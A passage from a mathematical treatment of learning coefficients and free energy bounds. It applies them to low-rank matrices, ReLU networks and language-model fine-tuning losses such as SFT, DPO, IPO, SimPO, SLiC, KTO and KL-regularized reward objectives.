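For d₁ = 1,000, d₂ = 20, H = 10 and r = 2, the minimum is at t = 0 and λ = 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the parameter count. A rank-2 matrix of this size has r(d₁ + d₂ − r) = 2,036 free parameters, and the surplus columns add only 144, which gives 2λ = 2,180. The surplus columns must contribute nothing to the product, and setting the 8 × 18 surplus block of the smaller factor to zero achieves this with the fewest constraints. The corresponding 998 × 8 block of the larger factor can then take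 any value. The reduction is smaller when the matrix is square. With d₁ = d₂ = 100 and the same H and r, λ is 582, compared with 1,000 for half the parameter count.

The case-by-case version of the formula in the theorem has a sign error when H + d₁ + d₂ + r is odd. For a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 1 with H = 2, it gives 3.25, while the minimum above gives the correct value of 3.5.

The constant is a more serious difficulty. Wang and Yang make it explicit, and its largest term is

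9(H − r + 2)²(d₁ + d₂ − r) log(2rd₁d₂).

In the 1,000 × 20 example, this constant is about 10.3 million. At n = one million, λ log n is about 15,000, and the penalty with half the parameter count in place of λ, 5,100 log n, is about 70,000. λ log n would exceed the constant only when log n is above 9,500. If the matrix's 20,000 entries lie between −1 and 1, the noise has variance 1 and β takes its best value, the constant alone keeps the bound above 1 until n reaches about 1.5 billion.

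Most of this constant probably comes from approximations in the proof. At each change of coordinates, the proof shrinks the region of integration to a convenient box and replaces K with a simpler upper bound, and the resulting slack accumulates. Estimating the integral directly could give a far smaller constant. Until someone does this, the formula for λ helps us understand the model, but the numerical bound is not useful for estimating its error.

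### ReLU networks

The second application is a ReLU network trained on noisy data from a smaller ReLU network. Nagayasu and Watanabe showed in 2023 that λ is then at most half the number of weights and biases in the smallest network that realizes the true function. Wang and Yang combine this result with the theorem to obtain a bound whose log n term does not depend on the size of the trained network.

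For example, suppose that 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output suffice. That network has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5, even if the trained network has 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters. This is because, when 995 of the hidden units are off for every input, the output depends on only 61 parameters, and the other 11,940 can vary without changing the output as long as those units stay off.

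If each of the 995 surplus units is off independently with prior probability ¼, then all of them are off with probability 4^(−995). The negative logarithm of this probability adds about 1,380 to the constant, while 30.5 log n is only about 421 at n = one million. Other optimal parameters, in which surplus units cancel one another, may reduce this contribution. Wang and Yang do not compute the constant for networks, and it can grow with width even though λ does not, so their bound doesn't show that excess width is harmless at a given sample size.

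Both applications rely on the assumption that the model contains the true matrix or function to verify the moment condition. For a network too small to represent the true function, the condition would need a separate proof, and it may not hold.

### Certificates, and losses without the variance condition

Alquier distinguishes empirical bounds, which one can compute from the data, from oracle bounds, which compare a method with the best achievable loss but contain unknown quantities. Wang and Yang's theorem is an oracle bound, because λ, V and the constant all depend on the true distribution. Empirical PAC-Bayes bounds have given useful guarantees for neural networks. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 in 2017 for networks with an error of about 0.03, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained a bound of 0.0279 for an error of about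 0.02. Both groups adapted their priors to the problem and used normal distributions over the weights instead of Gibbs posteriors, and their bounds do not contain λ.

An oracle bound in Alquier's tutorial covers bounded losses that fail the variance condition. Choosing ρ as in Wang and Yang's proof brings λ into it as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

⟨K⟩ ≤ βC²/4 + (2/(nβ)) · [−log ∫ exp(−nβK(w)/2) φ(w) dw + log(2/δ)].

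For the best β, this is C√(2λ log(nβ)/n) to leading order. The bound applies to the earlier medical threshold problem with 0–1 loss, where λ = ½. At n = one million and δ = 0.05, it gives 0.0038, with β near 0.008. The n^(−2/3) rate for this problem corresponds to about 0.0001, so the bound is valid but far from sharp.

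## Which supervised and preference losses are conditional log-likelihoods

A realizable conditional log-likelihood satisfies the variance condition almost automatically, and we can tell from a fine-tuning loss's formula alone whether the loss is a conditional log-likelihood.

### Two tests

The normalization test sums exp(−ℓ) over all possible outcomes for a fixed input. If the total does not depend on w, dividing by it turns the terms into probabilities, and ℓ is a conditional log-likelihood up to a constant. Each term may also be multiplied by a factor that does not depend on w. We may rescale ℓ by a constant before summing, because adjusting β compensates for the change. For example, twice the log loss passes the test after we halve it.

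A loss passes the **KL-comparison test** if K(w) lies between two positive multiples of the KL divergence of a realizable likelihood with the same parameters, and the variance condition holds. By the comparison rule, the loss then has the same λ and m as that likelihood. Watanabe's formula also holds if his analyticity and moment assumptions are met and the optimal parameter is finite. A loss that passes only this test does not define a predictive distribution or a natural value of β.

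### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the loss −log π_w(y | x), where π_w is the policy, x is a prompt and y is a demonstrated response. This loss is a sum over the tokens of y. The probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt sum to one, so the loss passes the normalization test.

Trainers often mask the prompt, counting only the response tokens in the loss. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that a transformer's loss on a whole text splits at any position into a term for the beginning and a term for the continuation given the beginning. Training therefore maximizes the likelihood of the response given the prompt if the prompt is masked, and of the whole text if it is not. If the model can reproduce the true distribution, leaving out the mask adds a nonnegative term to K, so masking never raises λ. In a conversation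 with several turns, masking also removes the user's later messages from the loss. Their true probabilities do not depend on w, so they are fixed factors, which the test allows.

Averaging a loss over tokens can stop it from being a conditional log-likelihood. Dividing by the total number of tokens in a large batch is nearly the same as dividing by a constant, which only rescales β. But dividing each response's loss by its own length |y| does more than rescale β, because the length is part of the outcome. The terms in the normalization test become π_w(y | x)^(1/|y|), and their sum over y depends on w, so the test fails. The best policy also changes, from q(y), the true probability of a response, to one proportional to q(y)/|y|. If responses of one token and of ten tokens are equally common, this policy produces the short one 91% of the time.

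The length-averaged loss still passes the KL-comparison test if the model contains this reweighted distribution q̃. For a given prompt, K is KL(q̃ ‖ π_w) multiplied by the mean of 1/|y|. Since 1/|y| is at most one, the variance condition holds with the same constant as for an ordinary likelihood with true distribution q̃.

No transformer reproduces the distribution of natural text exactly, so the variance condition must be assumed for supervised fine-tuning, even though the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Chen and Murfet partially justify measuring LLCs anyway. They decompose the distribution of continuations into patterns of decreasing strength and prove, under assumptions on the network's gradients, that LLC estimates are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns. The estimates therefore describe a coarser distribution, and β determines how coarse it is.

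### Reward models and DPO

Each preference example consists of a prompt, two responses y and y′ in random order, and a label a, which is +1 if the annotator prefers y and −1 otherwise. The losses below depend on the network mainly through a margin h, which is positive when the network ranks y above y′. Let η be the true probability that a = +1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes how developers train a reward model, a network that assigns a score r_w(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The loss for a pair of responses is −log σ(ah), where h = r_w(x, y) − r_w(x, y′) is the margin, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, and the label a is +1 if y is preferred and −1 if y′ is. This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring y are e^h. The loss passes the normalization test when the outcome is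 the label, because σ(h) + σ(−h) = 1. It would fail if the outcome were the winning text, because the values of σ do not sum to one over all texts.

DPO keeps this loss and defines the margin by the policy itself:

h = τ log[π_w(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − τ log[π_w(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)],

where π_ref is the fixed reference policy. DPO therefore passes too. The KL coefficient τ belongs to the model of the label, so changing τ is not equivalent to changing β. *Conditional log-likelihood* is also a wider class than Bradley–Terry. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes, the step from rewards to policies in DPO does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, so any model that turns a margin into probabilities summing to one would do.

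*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the excess loss on each pair is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the true probability η and one with the predicted probability σ(h). If the policy can match η on every pair, Watanabe's theory applies in full, and λ/n is the expected error in predicting the next label.

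A policy that predicts labels well does not necessarily generate good responses. Wills and colleagues prove that the accuracy of the implied choices is within √(2K) of the best possible accuracy, which is 14 percentage points for K = 0.01. But a positive margin means only that the policy has raised the odds of y over y′ relative to the reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

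### Smoothed labels and IPO

Some versions of DPO allow for labelling errors by mixing in a small weight ε for the opposite label:

ℓ = −(1 − ε) log σ(ah) − ε log σ(−ah).

For ε = 0.1, the sum of exp(−ℓ) over the two labels is 1 at h = 0 and 0.87 at h = 2, so this loss does not satisfy the normalization test. The similar loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(ah) + εσ(−ah)] does, because it is the negative log-likelihood of a label flipped with probability ε.

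The smoothed loss passes the KL-comparison test if the model contains the best margin for every pair. Its expected value is that of the ordinary DPO loss with η replaced by η̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)η, so K is exactly a KL divergence. On each sample, f is a weighted average of the two ordinary loss differences, so by Jensen's inequality f² is at most the same weighted average of their squares. The mean of f² is therefore no larger than it would be for ordinary DPO with label probability η̃, and the variance condition holds with the same constant.

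Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic function with a square. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive a loss that, up to a constant factor depending on τ, equals

(h − a/2)²,

with the same margin as DPO. This is squared error for a response that takes only the values ½ and −½. If the response could be any real number, exp(−ℓ) would be a Gaussian density times a constant, and the loss would pass the normalization test. Over the two actual labels, however, the sum is 1.56 at h = 0 and 0.88 at h = 1.

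The failure matters little for the free energy, because the earlier result for squared error requires only the right mean and a finite variance. The best margin for a pair is η − ½, and the variance of a/2 is at most ¼. If the model contains the best margins and |h − (η − ½)| never exceeds D, then E[f²] ≤ (D² + 1)·K. The excess loss K is the mean squared difference between h and the best margin, which equals the KL divergence between Gaussians up to a constant factor.

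IPO and DPO generally learn different policies. When 80% of annotators prefer y, the best margin is 0.3 for IPO and log 4 = 1.39 for DPO. Because the learning coefficient λ depends on the optimal function, it can also differ between the two methods. *DPO Unchained* (2025) relates both methods to proper losses, which score probability forecasts and are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. In its framework, DPO uses the log loss in two places, and IPO uses a square loss in one of them.

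### SimPO and ties that nobody records

SimPO does not use a reference policy. Its margin h is τ times the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, and its loss is −log σ(ah − γ) for a fixed γ > 0. Meng and colleagues recommend values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With γ = 1, the probabilities of the two labels sum to 0.54 at h = 0 and 0.90 at h = 3.

The missing probability can be read as the probability of a tie. In P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model, an annotator prefers y with probability σ(h − γ), prefers y′ with probability σ(−h − γ), and otherwise declares a tie. SimPO's loss is the negative log-likelihood of this model for data that contain no ties. If annotators could not declare ties, the model is misspecified. If they could, but the ties were deleted, the correct likelihood would divide σ(ah − γ) by the probability of no tie, which depends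 on w. Leaving out this divisor inflates the margin. For example, with γ = 1 and a true margin of 1, the expected SimPO loss is smallest at a margin of 2.21.

Meng and colleagues note that such a margin is known as a home advantage in Bradley–Terry models. The analogy is imperfect, because a home advantage belongs to one side whether or not it wins, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, whereas SimPO subtracts γ from whichever response won. R-DPO, a method in their list that adjusts for length, adds a multiple of |y_w| − |y_l|, the winner's length minus the loser's. This term changes sign when the two responses swap roles, so R-DPO's probabilities also sum to one.

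SimPO can still pass the KL-comparison test. Its loss has slope at most 1 in h and positive curvature on any bounded range of margins, so the earlier criterion for losses that score predictions applies if the model contains the best margin for every pair. This condition can fail when a prompt has three or more responses, because all the margins above are differences of scores, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 4 to 1 for A over C. Then only DPO's best margins satisfy this equation.

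| Loss | Best margin, A over B and B over C | Best margin, A over C | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| DPO, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| SimPO, γ = 1 | 1.20 | 2.15 | 0.25 |

The variance condition holds despite the discrepancy if the policy can give each response any score within fixed bounds. The possible margins then form a convex set, so the earlier result for convex sets of predictions implies the condition for all four losses. A network of fixed size may not be able to represent all these scores.

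### SLiC and KTO

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) as logistic, squared and hinge losses, respectively, of the same margin. Meng and colleagues list the SLiC loss as max(0, δ − ah) plus a multiple of −log π_w(y_w | x), where h is the difference in log-probability between the responses.

The hinge part alone fails both tests. As in the earlier hinge-loss examples, its exponentials do not sum to a constant. When most but not all preferences for a pair agree, the expected loss also has a corner at the best margin, which is δ in the majority's direction. If there are finitely many kinds of pairs and the model reaches the best margin on each, the power rule makes λ twice that of a squared loss with the same optimum.

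The variance condition also fails on pairs that divide annotators evenly. Every margin from −δ to δ has the same expected loss, but any two of these margins have different losses on each sample. With n labels of one such pair, choosing whichever end of the interval fits the labels better lowers the total loss by about 0.8δ√n on average, or 80δ for n = 10,000. On unanimous pairs, the hinge part can have a flat region with λ = 0, as before.

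The second part of the SLiC loss removes this flat region. If the policy that best fits the winning responses already has margins above δ on every pair, the hinge part is zero near that policy. SLiC then has the same λ as supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than pairs of responses. Define v = τ log[π_w(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − z, where z is an estimate of τ times the divergence from the reference policy. With equal weights for both labels, the loss is, up to a constant, −σ(v) for a good response and −σ(−v) for a bad one. Meng and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, presumably a misprint, since it would reward the policy for making bad responses more likely.

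KTO also fails the normalization test. If a fraction g of annotators call a response good, its expected loss is a constant minus (2g − 1)σ(v). When g is below one half and z is fixed, lowering v always reduces this loss, so the optimal policy gives the response probability zero, provided that some acceptable response can take up the probability. The optimum is therefore at infinity in the logits even when annotators disagree, whereas for DPO this happens only when the labels are unanimous. When g = ½, the expected loss is the same for all v, but the loss on each individual label still depends on v, so the variance condition fails as it does for the hinge.

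The next table summarizes the results for bounded margins. The third column assumes that the optimum is finite and that the model contains the best predictions. For the preference losses other than SLiC and KTO, a convex set of margins can replace the second assumption.

| Loss | Conditional log-likelihood? | KL comparison and variance condition? | Optimum when all annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
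| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, of the response | Yes | Not applicable |
| The same, averaged over each response's length | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Reward model, DPO | Yes, of the label | Yes | Infinite margin |
| DPO with smoothed labels | No | Yes | h = log((1 − ε)/ε) |
| IPO | Only for a continuous response | Yes | h = ½ |
| SimPO | Only if ties are possible | Yes | Infinite margin |
| SLiC, hinge part | No | No | Any h ≥ δ |
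| KTO | No | No | Infinite logits |

### Preferences that no score explains

A loss can be a conditional log-likelihood even if the model behind it is wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) calls the Bradley–Terry model a strong assumption, and it can fail when preferences are pooled across annotators. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. A randomly chosen annotator then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle.

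Wills and colleagues measure such violations by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses. The sum is zero on every triangle exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits. They call the mean square of this sum the triangle-curl. They prove that the excess loss of the best score-based model is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl plus an approximation error for the chosen class of scores. If all probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. In the example, with responses drawn uniformly and independently, the lower bound is 0.018 and the upper bound is 0.040. Equal scores are optimal by symmetry, with an excess loss of 0.038 that a larger network cannot reduce.

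In the free energy formula, this unavoidable loss is part of L(w₀), not K. The variance condition depends on whether the best available policy is unique. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, that DPO has exactly one optimal policy for a finite list of responses when the sampling and reference probabilities are all positive. Since a fully flexible policy also has a convex set of margins, a cycle alone does not break the variance condition. A restricted policy can break it. For example, a policy that could only give the three responses the scores 1, 0 and −1 in one of the annotators' orders would have three equally good optima that predict different labels, and the free energy would then contain the √n term described earlier.

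Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO on four responses with cyclic preferences. They report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. If the pairs were sampled uniformly, minimizing the DPO loss would also favour the fourth response. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, and the fourth response has the highest average win rate. The reported difference presumably comes from the sampling or the optimization.

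### Unanimous labels and the meaning of n

When every annotator prefers y to y′, the DPO loss has its minimum at infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then never produces y′, however large τ is. They confirmed this with three responses in a fixed order of preference. For every τ they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always gives the top response, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. Wills and colleagues exclude unanimous preferences from their theorems.

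When the labels are unanimous, the λ of DPO depends on τ as well as on the prior. Suppose there are two responses, τ = 0.1, and the prior is uniform on the losing response's probability p. Then K shrinks like p^0.1 as p approaches 0, so λ = 10 for a model with one free parameter.

Annotators in a small sample can all agree even when the population does not. If three annotators each prefer y with probability 0.8, all three choose it 51% of the time. The population's optimal margin is finite here, but training can push the margin on such a pair far beyond it. An LLC estimate at the trained parameter may then give little information about K near the population optimum.

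When an annotator ranks k responses to one prompt and a developer converts the ranking into k(k − 1)/2 pairs, the DPO loss summed over those pairs is not a log-likelihood of the ranking. The pairs are not independent, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. For k = 3, there are eight ways to label the three pairs but only six rankings. The product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, summed over the six rankings, should always be 1, but it is 0.75 when all scores are equal and only approaches 1 as the scores separate. Rafailov and colleagues also derive DPO for the Plackett–Luce model, whose probabilities for complete rankings do sum to 1.

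The converted pairs still satisfy the variance condition if one treats each prompt, with all its pairs, as one sample. The n in the formula is then the number of independent prompts. When a Bradley–Terry model fits each pair separately, averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs leaves the constant c unchanged, again by Jensen's inequality. With four responses per prompt, counting the six pairs as separate samples would add λ log 6, or about 1.8λ, to the penalty. Summing the six pair losses instead of averaging them is equivalent to multiplying β by six.

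### DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same network

A preference label depends only on the two responses the annotator saw, while the likelihood of a demonstration depends on every possible response, because the probabilities must sum to one. To compare the learning coefficients for demonstrations and preferences, suppose both methods use the same network, prior and target policy π*. Demonstrations come from π*, and preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards τ log(π*/π_ref). The two responses in each pair are drawn independently from a distribution μ. Let g(y) = log[π_w(y | x)/π*(y | x)], and assume that g is bounded.

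For supervised fine-tuning, K is KL(π* ‖ π_w), which lies between two multiples of the variance of g under π*. For DPO, the error in the margin is τ[g(y) − g(y′)], so K lies between two multiples of the variance of g under μ. The comparison rule then gives two results:

- If the ratio μ/π* stays between two positive constants, DPO and supervised fine-tuning have the same λ and m.
- If μ/π* is bounded above but μ misses some responses, the λ of DPO is at most that of supervised fine-tuning.

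The value of τ does not affect either result, because it only multiplies K by a constant.

In the simplest case, a policy has a separate logit for each of k responses, and the preference pairs cover c of them. Supervised fine-tuning then has λ = (k − 1)/2 and DPO has λ = (c − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, ten of which appear in pairs, λ is 499.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 for DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that when the log-probabilities are linear in a list of features, up to normalization, IPO becomes linear regression on the difference between the two responses' features. IPO's λ is then half the dimension of the space these differences span, and DPO has the same λ if its optimum is finite.

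When responses share weights, the number of responses does not determine λ. Suppose that three responses have logits ab, 0 and a + b, the target policy is uniform, and (a, b) has a uniform prior on [−1, 1]². For supervised fine-tuning, K is comparable to a²b² + (a + b)². Near its only zero, a = b = 0, K behaves like the sum of a square and a fourth power in the earlier example, so λ = 3/4. If all pairs compare the first two responses, K for DPO is comparable to a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The point a = 1, b = 0 is optimal for DPO, although it gives the third response a probability of 58% instead of the target's 33%.

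Other papers describe the same freedom without using λ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which IPO has infinitely many optimal policies because the preference pairs never include the third. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that some optimal IPO policies can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to a reference policy with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when the only label prefers the second response to the first. Training lowers the unnormalized likelihoods of both of these responses, so the third gains probability although no annotator has seen it.

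Demonstrations restrict the missing response much more strongly than preference pairs do. If they include only the first two responses, supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of the third to zero. With a uniform prior over the three probabilities, the excess loss of fine-tuning grows in proportion to the third probability and quadratically with errors in the ratio of the other two, so λ = 1 + ½ = 3/2. DPO on pairs of the first two responses has a smaller penalty, with λ = ½, because its loss does not depend on the third probability. How often the policy produces the third response therefore depends on the prior.

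## Reward-weighted and KL-regularized objectives

A reward is a number that a program or a trained model assigns to a response. The simplest way to train on rewards is to use them as weights in the supervised loss:

ℓ = −r(x, y) · log π_w(y | x),

where the responses y come from a fixed sampling policy μ. This method is called reward-weighted regression. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007.

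### Weighted likelihoods

Suppose that rewards are never negative, and let Z(x) be the mean reward of μ's responses to prompt x. The tilted distribution

μ_r(y | x) = μ(y | x) · r(x, y) / Z(x)

gives more probability to responses with higher rewards. For each prompt, the expected loss is Z(x) times the cross-entropy between μ_r and π_w, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. The cross-entropy is KL(μ_r ‖ π_w) plus the entropy of μ_r, which does not depend on w. If the model contains the tilted distribution for every prompt, then

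K(w) = E_x[Z(x) · KL(μ_r ‖ π_w)].

To check the variance condition, let g = log(μ_r/π_w), so that f = r·g. If no reward exceeds r_max, then r² ≤ r_max·r, and

E[f²] ≤ r_max · E[r·g²] = r_max · E_x[Z(x) · (mean of g² under μ_r)].

When g is bounded, the argument for realizable likelihoods shows that the mean of g² is at most c·KL(μ_r ‖ π_w), so the variance condition holds with constant c·r_max. The loss has the same λ and m as maximum likelihood on tilted data, with each prompt weighted by Z(x).

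The weights can change λ because they change the target. For example, the earlier network gives three responses the logits ab, 0 and a + b, with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]². If μ = (¼, ¼, ½) and the rewards are 1, 1 and ½, then every product μ·r equals ¼, so Z = ¾ and the tilted distribution is uniform.

Unweighted fine-tuning has two optima, the solutions of ab = 0 and a + b = log 2. Both are regular points, so λ = 1. With the weights, the only optimum is a = b = 0, where λ = 3/4, as before. At a = log 2, b = 0, the policy equals μ and the excess weighted loss is 0.0425, which is 3/4 of the KL divergence of 0.0566.

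Developers often repeat the procedure, sampling from the newly trained policy and weighting again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, describe this as a sequence of KL minimizations, each with a new target. If every round reaches its target, the third response's probability goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. In the example, λ is 3/4 in the first round and 1 in the second. The third target requires a + b = −log 4 with ab = 0, which has no solution in the square. The free energy formula applies to each round separately, and only while the model contains the target.

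Wang and colleagues also study how fast the repeated procedure works when each of k responses has its own logit and the gradients are exact. If the best response starts with a small probability p, updating the sampling policy after every gradient step can leave training near worse policies for at least about p^(−(k−1)) steps. Updating it only about every 1/p steps reduces the time to about (1/p)·log(1/p) steps. For p = 0.01 and k = 3, these times are 10,000 and 460 steps, up to constants. The learning coefficient does not predict such differences because it measures the volume of nearly optimal parameters, not the path gradient steps take to them.

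### Filtered responses and soft labels

If rewards are 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, reward-weighted regression is equivalent to fine-tuning on the correct responses only. These responses are independent draws from μ conditional on success, and their loss, −log π_w, is an exact conditional negative log-likelihood, with n equal to the number of responses kept. If a tenth of the responses are kept, the penalty λ log n is lower by λ log 10, or about 2.3λ, than if n counted every response.

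The target gives wrong responses probability zero, as in the earlier example where the demonstrations omit one of three responses. With one wrong response out of three and the same uniform prior, λ is again 3/2.

Graded rewards also allow filtering, which keeps each response with probability r/r_max. In the three-response example, about 7,500 of 10,000 responses survive, and they are ordinary samples from the uniform distribution. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a garment-folding robot, instead draws stored examples with probabilities proportional to their weights, and notes that this is equivalent in expectation to weighting the loss. However, repeated draws of the same stored example are copies, so they do not increase n.

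Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's full distribution q rather than on single responses:

ℓ = −Σ_y q(y | x) · log π_w(y | x).

If the student can match the teacher, f is KL(q ‖ π_w) for the given prompt, which is never negative. The excess loss K is the same as for training on responses sampled from the teacher, and therefore so is λ, but the noise is smaller. If f never exceeds M, then E[f²] ≤ M·K. When the losses are continuous in w, uniformly over prompts, M tends to zero near the optimum, so the singular fluctuation ν is zero. In a regular model at β = 1, Watanabe's formula gives an expected excess Gibbs loss of d/(2n) for soft labels and d/n for one sampled response per prompt.

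### Exponential weights

An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. Advantage-weighted regression gives each sample the weight exp(A/τ), where A is its advantage. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives the target μ·exp(A/τ)/Z as the policy that maximizes expected advantage minus τ times the KL divergence from μ. It then fits a model to this target by supervised learning. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) extends this family of methods to language models.

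These weights are positive, so the same proof applies when advantages have an upper limit A_max. But the constant becomes c·exp(A_max/τ), and the exponential is about 22,000 when A_max = 1 and τ = 0.1.

If the weights have no upper limit, the variance condition can fail. Suppose the probability of an advantage above t falls like exp(−t/s). The weights then have a finite mean if τ > s, but a finite variance only if τ > 2s. When s < τ < 2s, the population loss exists but E[f²] is generally infinite. The sum of n weights then has fluctuations of order n^(s/τ), and in a regular one-parameter model this noise can lower the free energy by an amount of order n^(2s/τ − 1), which is n^(1/3) when τ = 1.5s.

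*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) caps the exponential weights to keep training numerically stable. A cap also restores the variance condition if the model contains the new target, which is proportional to μ times the capped weight.

### Negative weights

Using advantages directly as weights makes some weights negative. In the three-response example, subtracting the mean reward of ¾ leaves weights of ¼, ¼ and −¼. The expected loss is

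(1/16) · (2 log π₃ − log π₁ − log π₂),

which tends to minus infinity as π₃ approaches zero. There is no minimum loss from which to measure K, so λ does not exist.

If each response has its own logit θ, the normalizing terms cancel and the loss is the linear function (2θ₃ − θ₁ − θ₂)/16. With a standard normal prior on the logits and β = 1, the noise-free free energy is −0.0117n², which is about −1.2 million at n = 10,000. If the logits are restricted to [−B, B], the loss has a minimum at a corner of the box. Under a uniform prior, λ is then 3 because K rises linearly from that corner along all three coordinates, so λ reflects the shape of the box and not the responses.

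Le Roux and colleagues split the general loss into KL divergences. With baseline b, it equals, up to a constant,

R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π_w) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π_w) − b · KL(μ ‖ π_w).

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the tilted distributions for positive and negative rewards, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the corresponding average absolute rewards. The last term has zero gradient when π_w = μ, so a baseline does not affect the expected update when responses come from the current policy. Once π_w differs from μ, a positive baseline pushes π_w further from μ.

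They observed the consequences when they trained the language model Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 and −1. The plain update improved accuracy at first, but by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. Training only on correct responses was stable but less accurate than their method, which keeps the wrong responses and multiplies each one's update by π_w/μ, capped at 1. With this factor, the loss has a lower bound. Near the optimum, a wrong response adds an amount to the loss proportional to its probability, so with three responses, one of them wrong, λ is again 3/2. Negative examples can therefore be useful without making λ undefined, provided the loss limits their effect.

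### KL-regularized reward as a divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes expected reward minus τ·KL(π_w ‖ π_ref). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) rewrites the objective in terms of the target policy

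π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) now denotes the normalizing sum. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result gives, for each prompt,

E[r] − τ·KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) = τ log Z(x) − τ·KL(π_w ‖ π*).

If the model contains π*, then K(w) = τ·E_x[KL(π_w ‖ π*)]. The KL divergence here is reverse because the trained policy π_w comes first. Maximum likelihood instead minimizes the forward divergence KL(π* ‖ π_w), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as closer to the objective used in distillation.

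The forward and reverse KL divergences have the same λ when |log(π_w/π*)| is bounded by a constant M. Both divergences then lie between positive multiples of the mean square of this log ratio, so the comparison rule applies. The reverse divergence is between 0.72 and 1.39 times the forward one for M = 1, and between 0.24 and 4.2 times for M = 5. With π_ref = (¼, ¼, ½), rewards 1, 1 and ½, and τ = 0.72, the target is again uniform, so the network with logits ab, 0 and a + b again has λ = 3/4. If the model does not contain π*, the two divergences usually have different minimizers, and λ may differ.

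The free energy formula also needs an empirical loss on fixed samples, whereas the responses here come from π_w and change with w. One can fix the samples by giving each prompt a random seed that determines which response each policy produces. The loss on a seed is then

τ log(π_w(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) = τ log(π_w(y | x)/π*(y | x)) − τ log Z(x).

At the optimum the first term on the right is zero for every response, so f = τ log(π_w/π*). The mean of exp(−f/τ) under π_w is the sum of π* over all responses, which is one. This is the identity used to prove the variance condition for realizable likelihoods, with the model and the true distribution exchanged. It gives E[f²] ≤ cτ·K(w).

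Watanabe's proof does not apply to KL-regularized reward with fixed seeds, because the loss on a seed jumps when a small change in w produces a different response. The earlier high-temperature proof allows such jumps, so the free energy formula still holds for small β if the log ratios are bounded, K obeys the volume law, and the model contains π*.

If the model does not contain π*, different responses generally have different losses at the optimum. In a regular model, a small move in w changes the response on a fraction of seeds proportional to the distance moved, and each change alters the loss by order one. K is quadratic in the distance, so the noise term is of order n^(1/3), as with the medical threshold.

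Another option is to keep responses from a fixed policy μ and multiply their losses by the importance ratio π_w/μ. The variance condition then holds if π* is in the model and the ratios are bounded. However, the ratio is a product over tokens, so the bound on it is useless in practice for long responses. If each token contributes a factor of 1.1, the ratio after 500 tokens is about 5 × 10²⁰.

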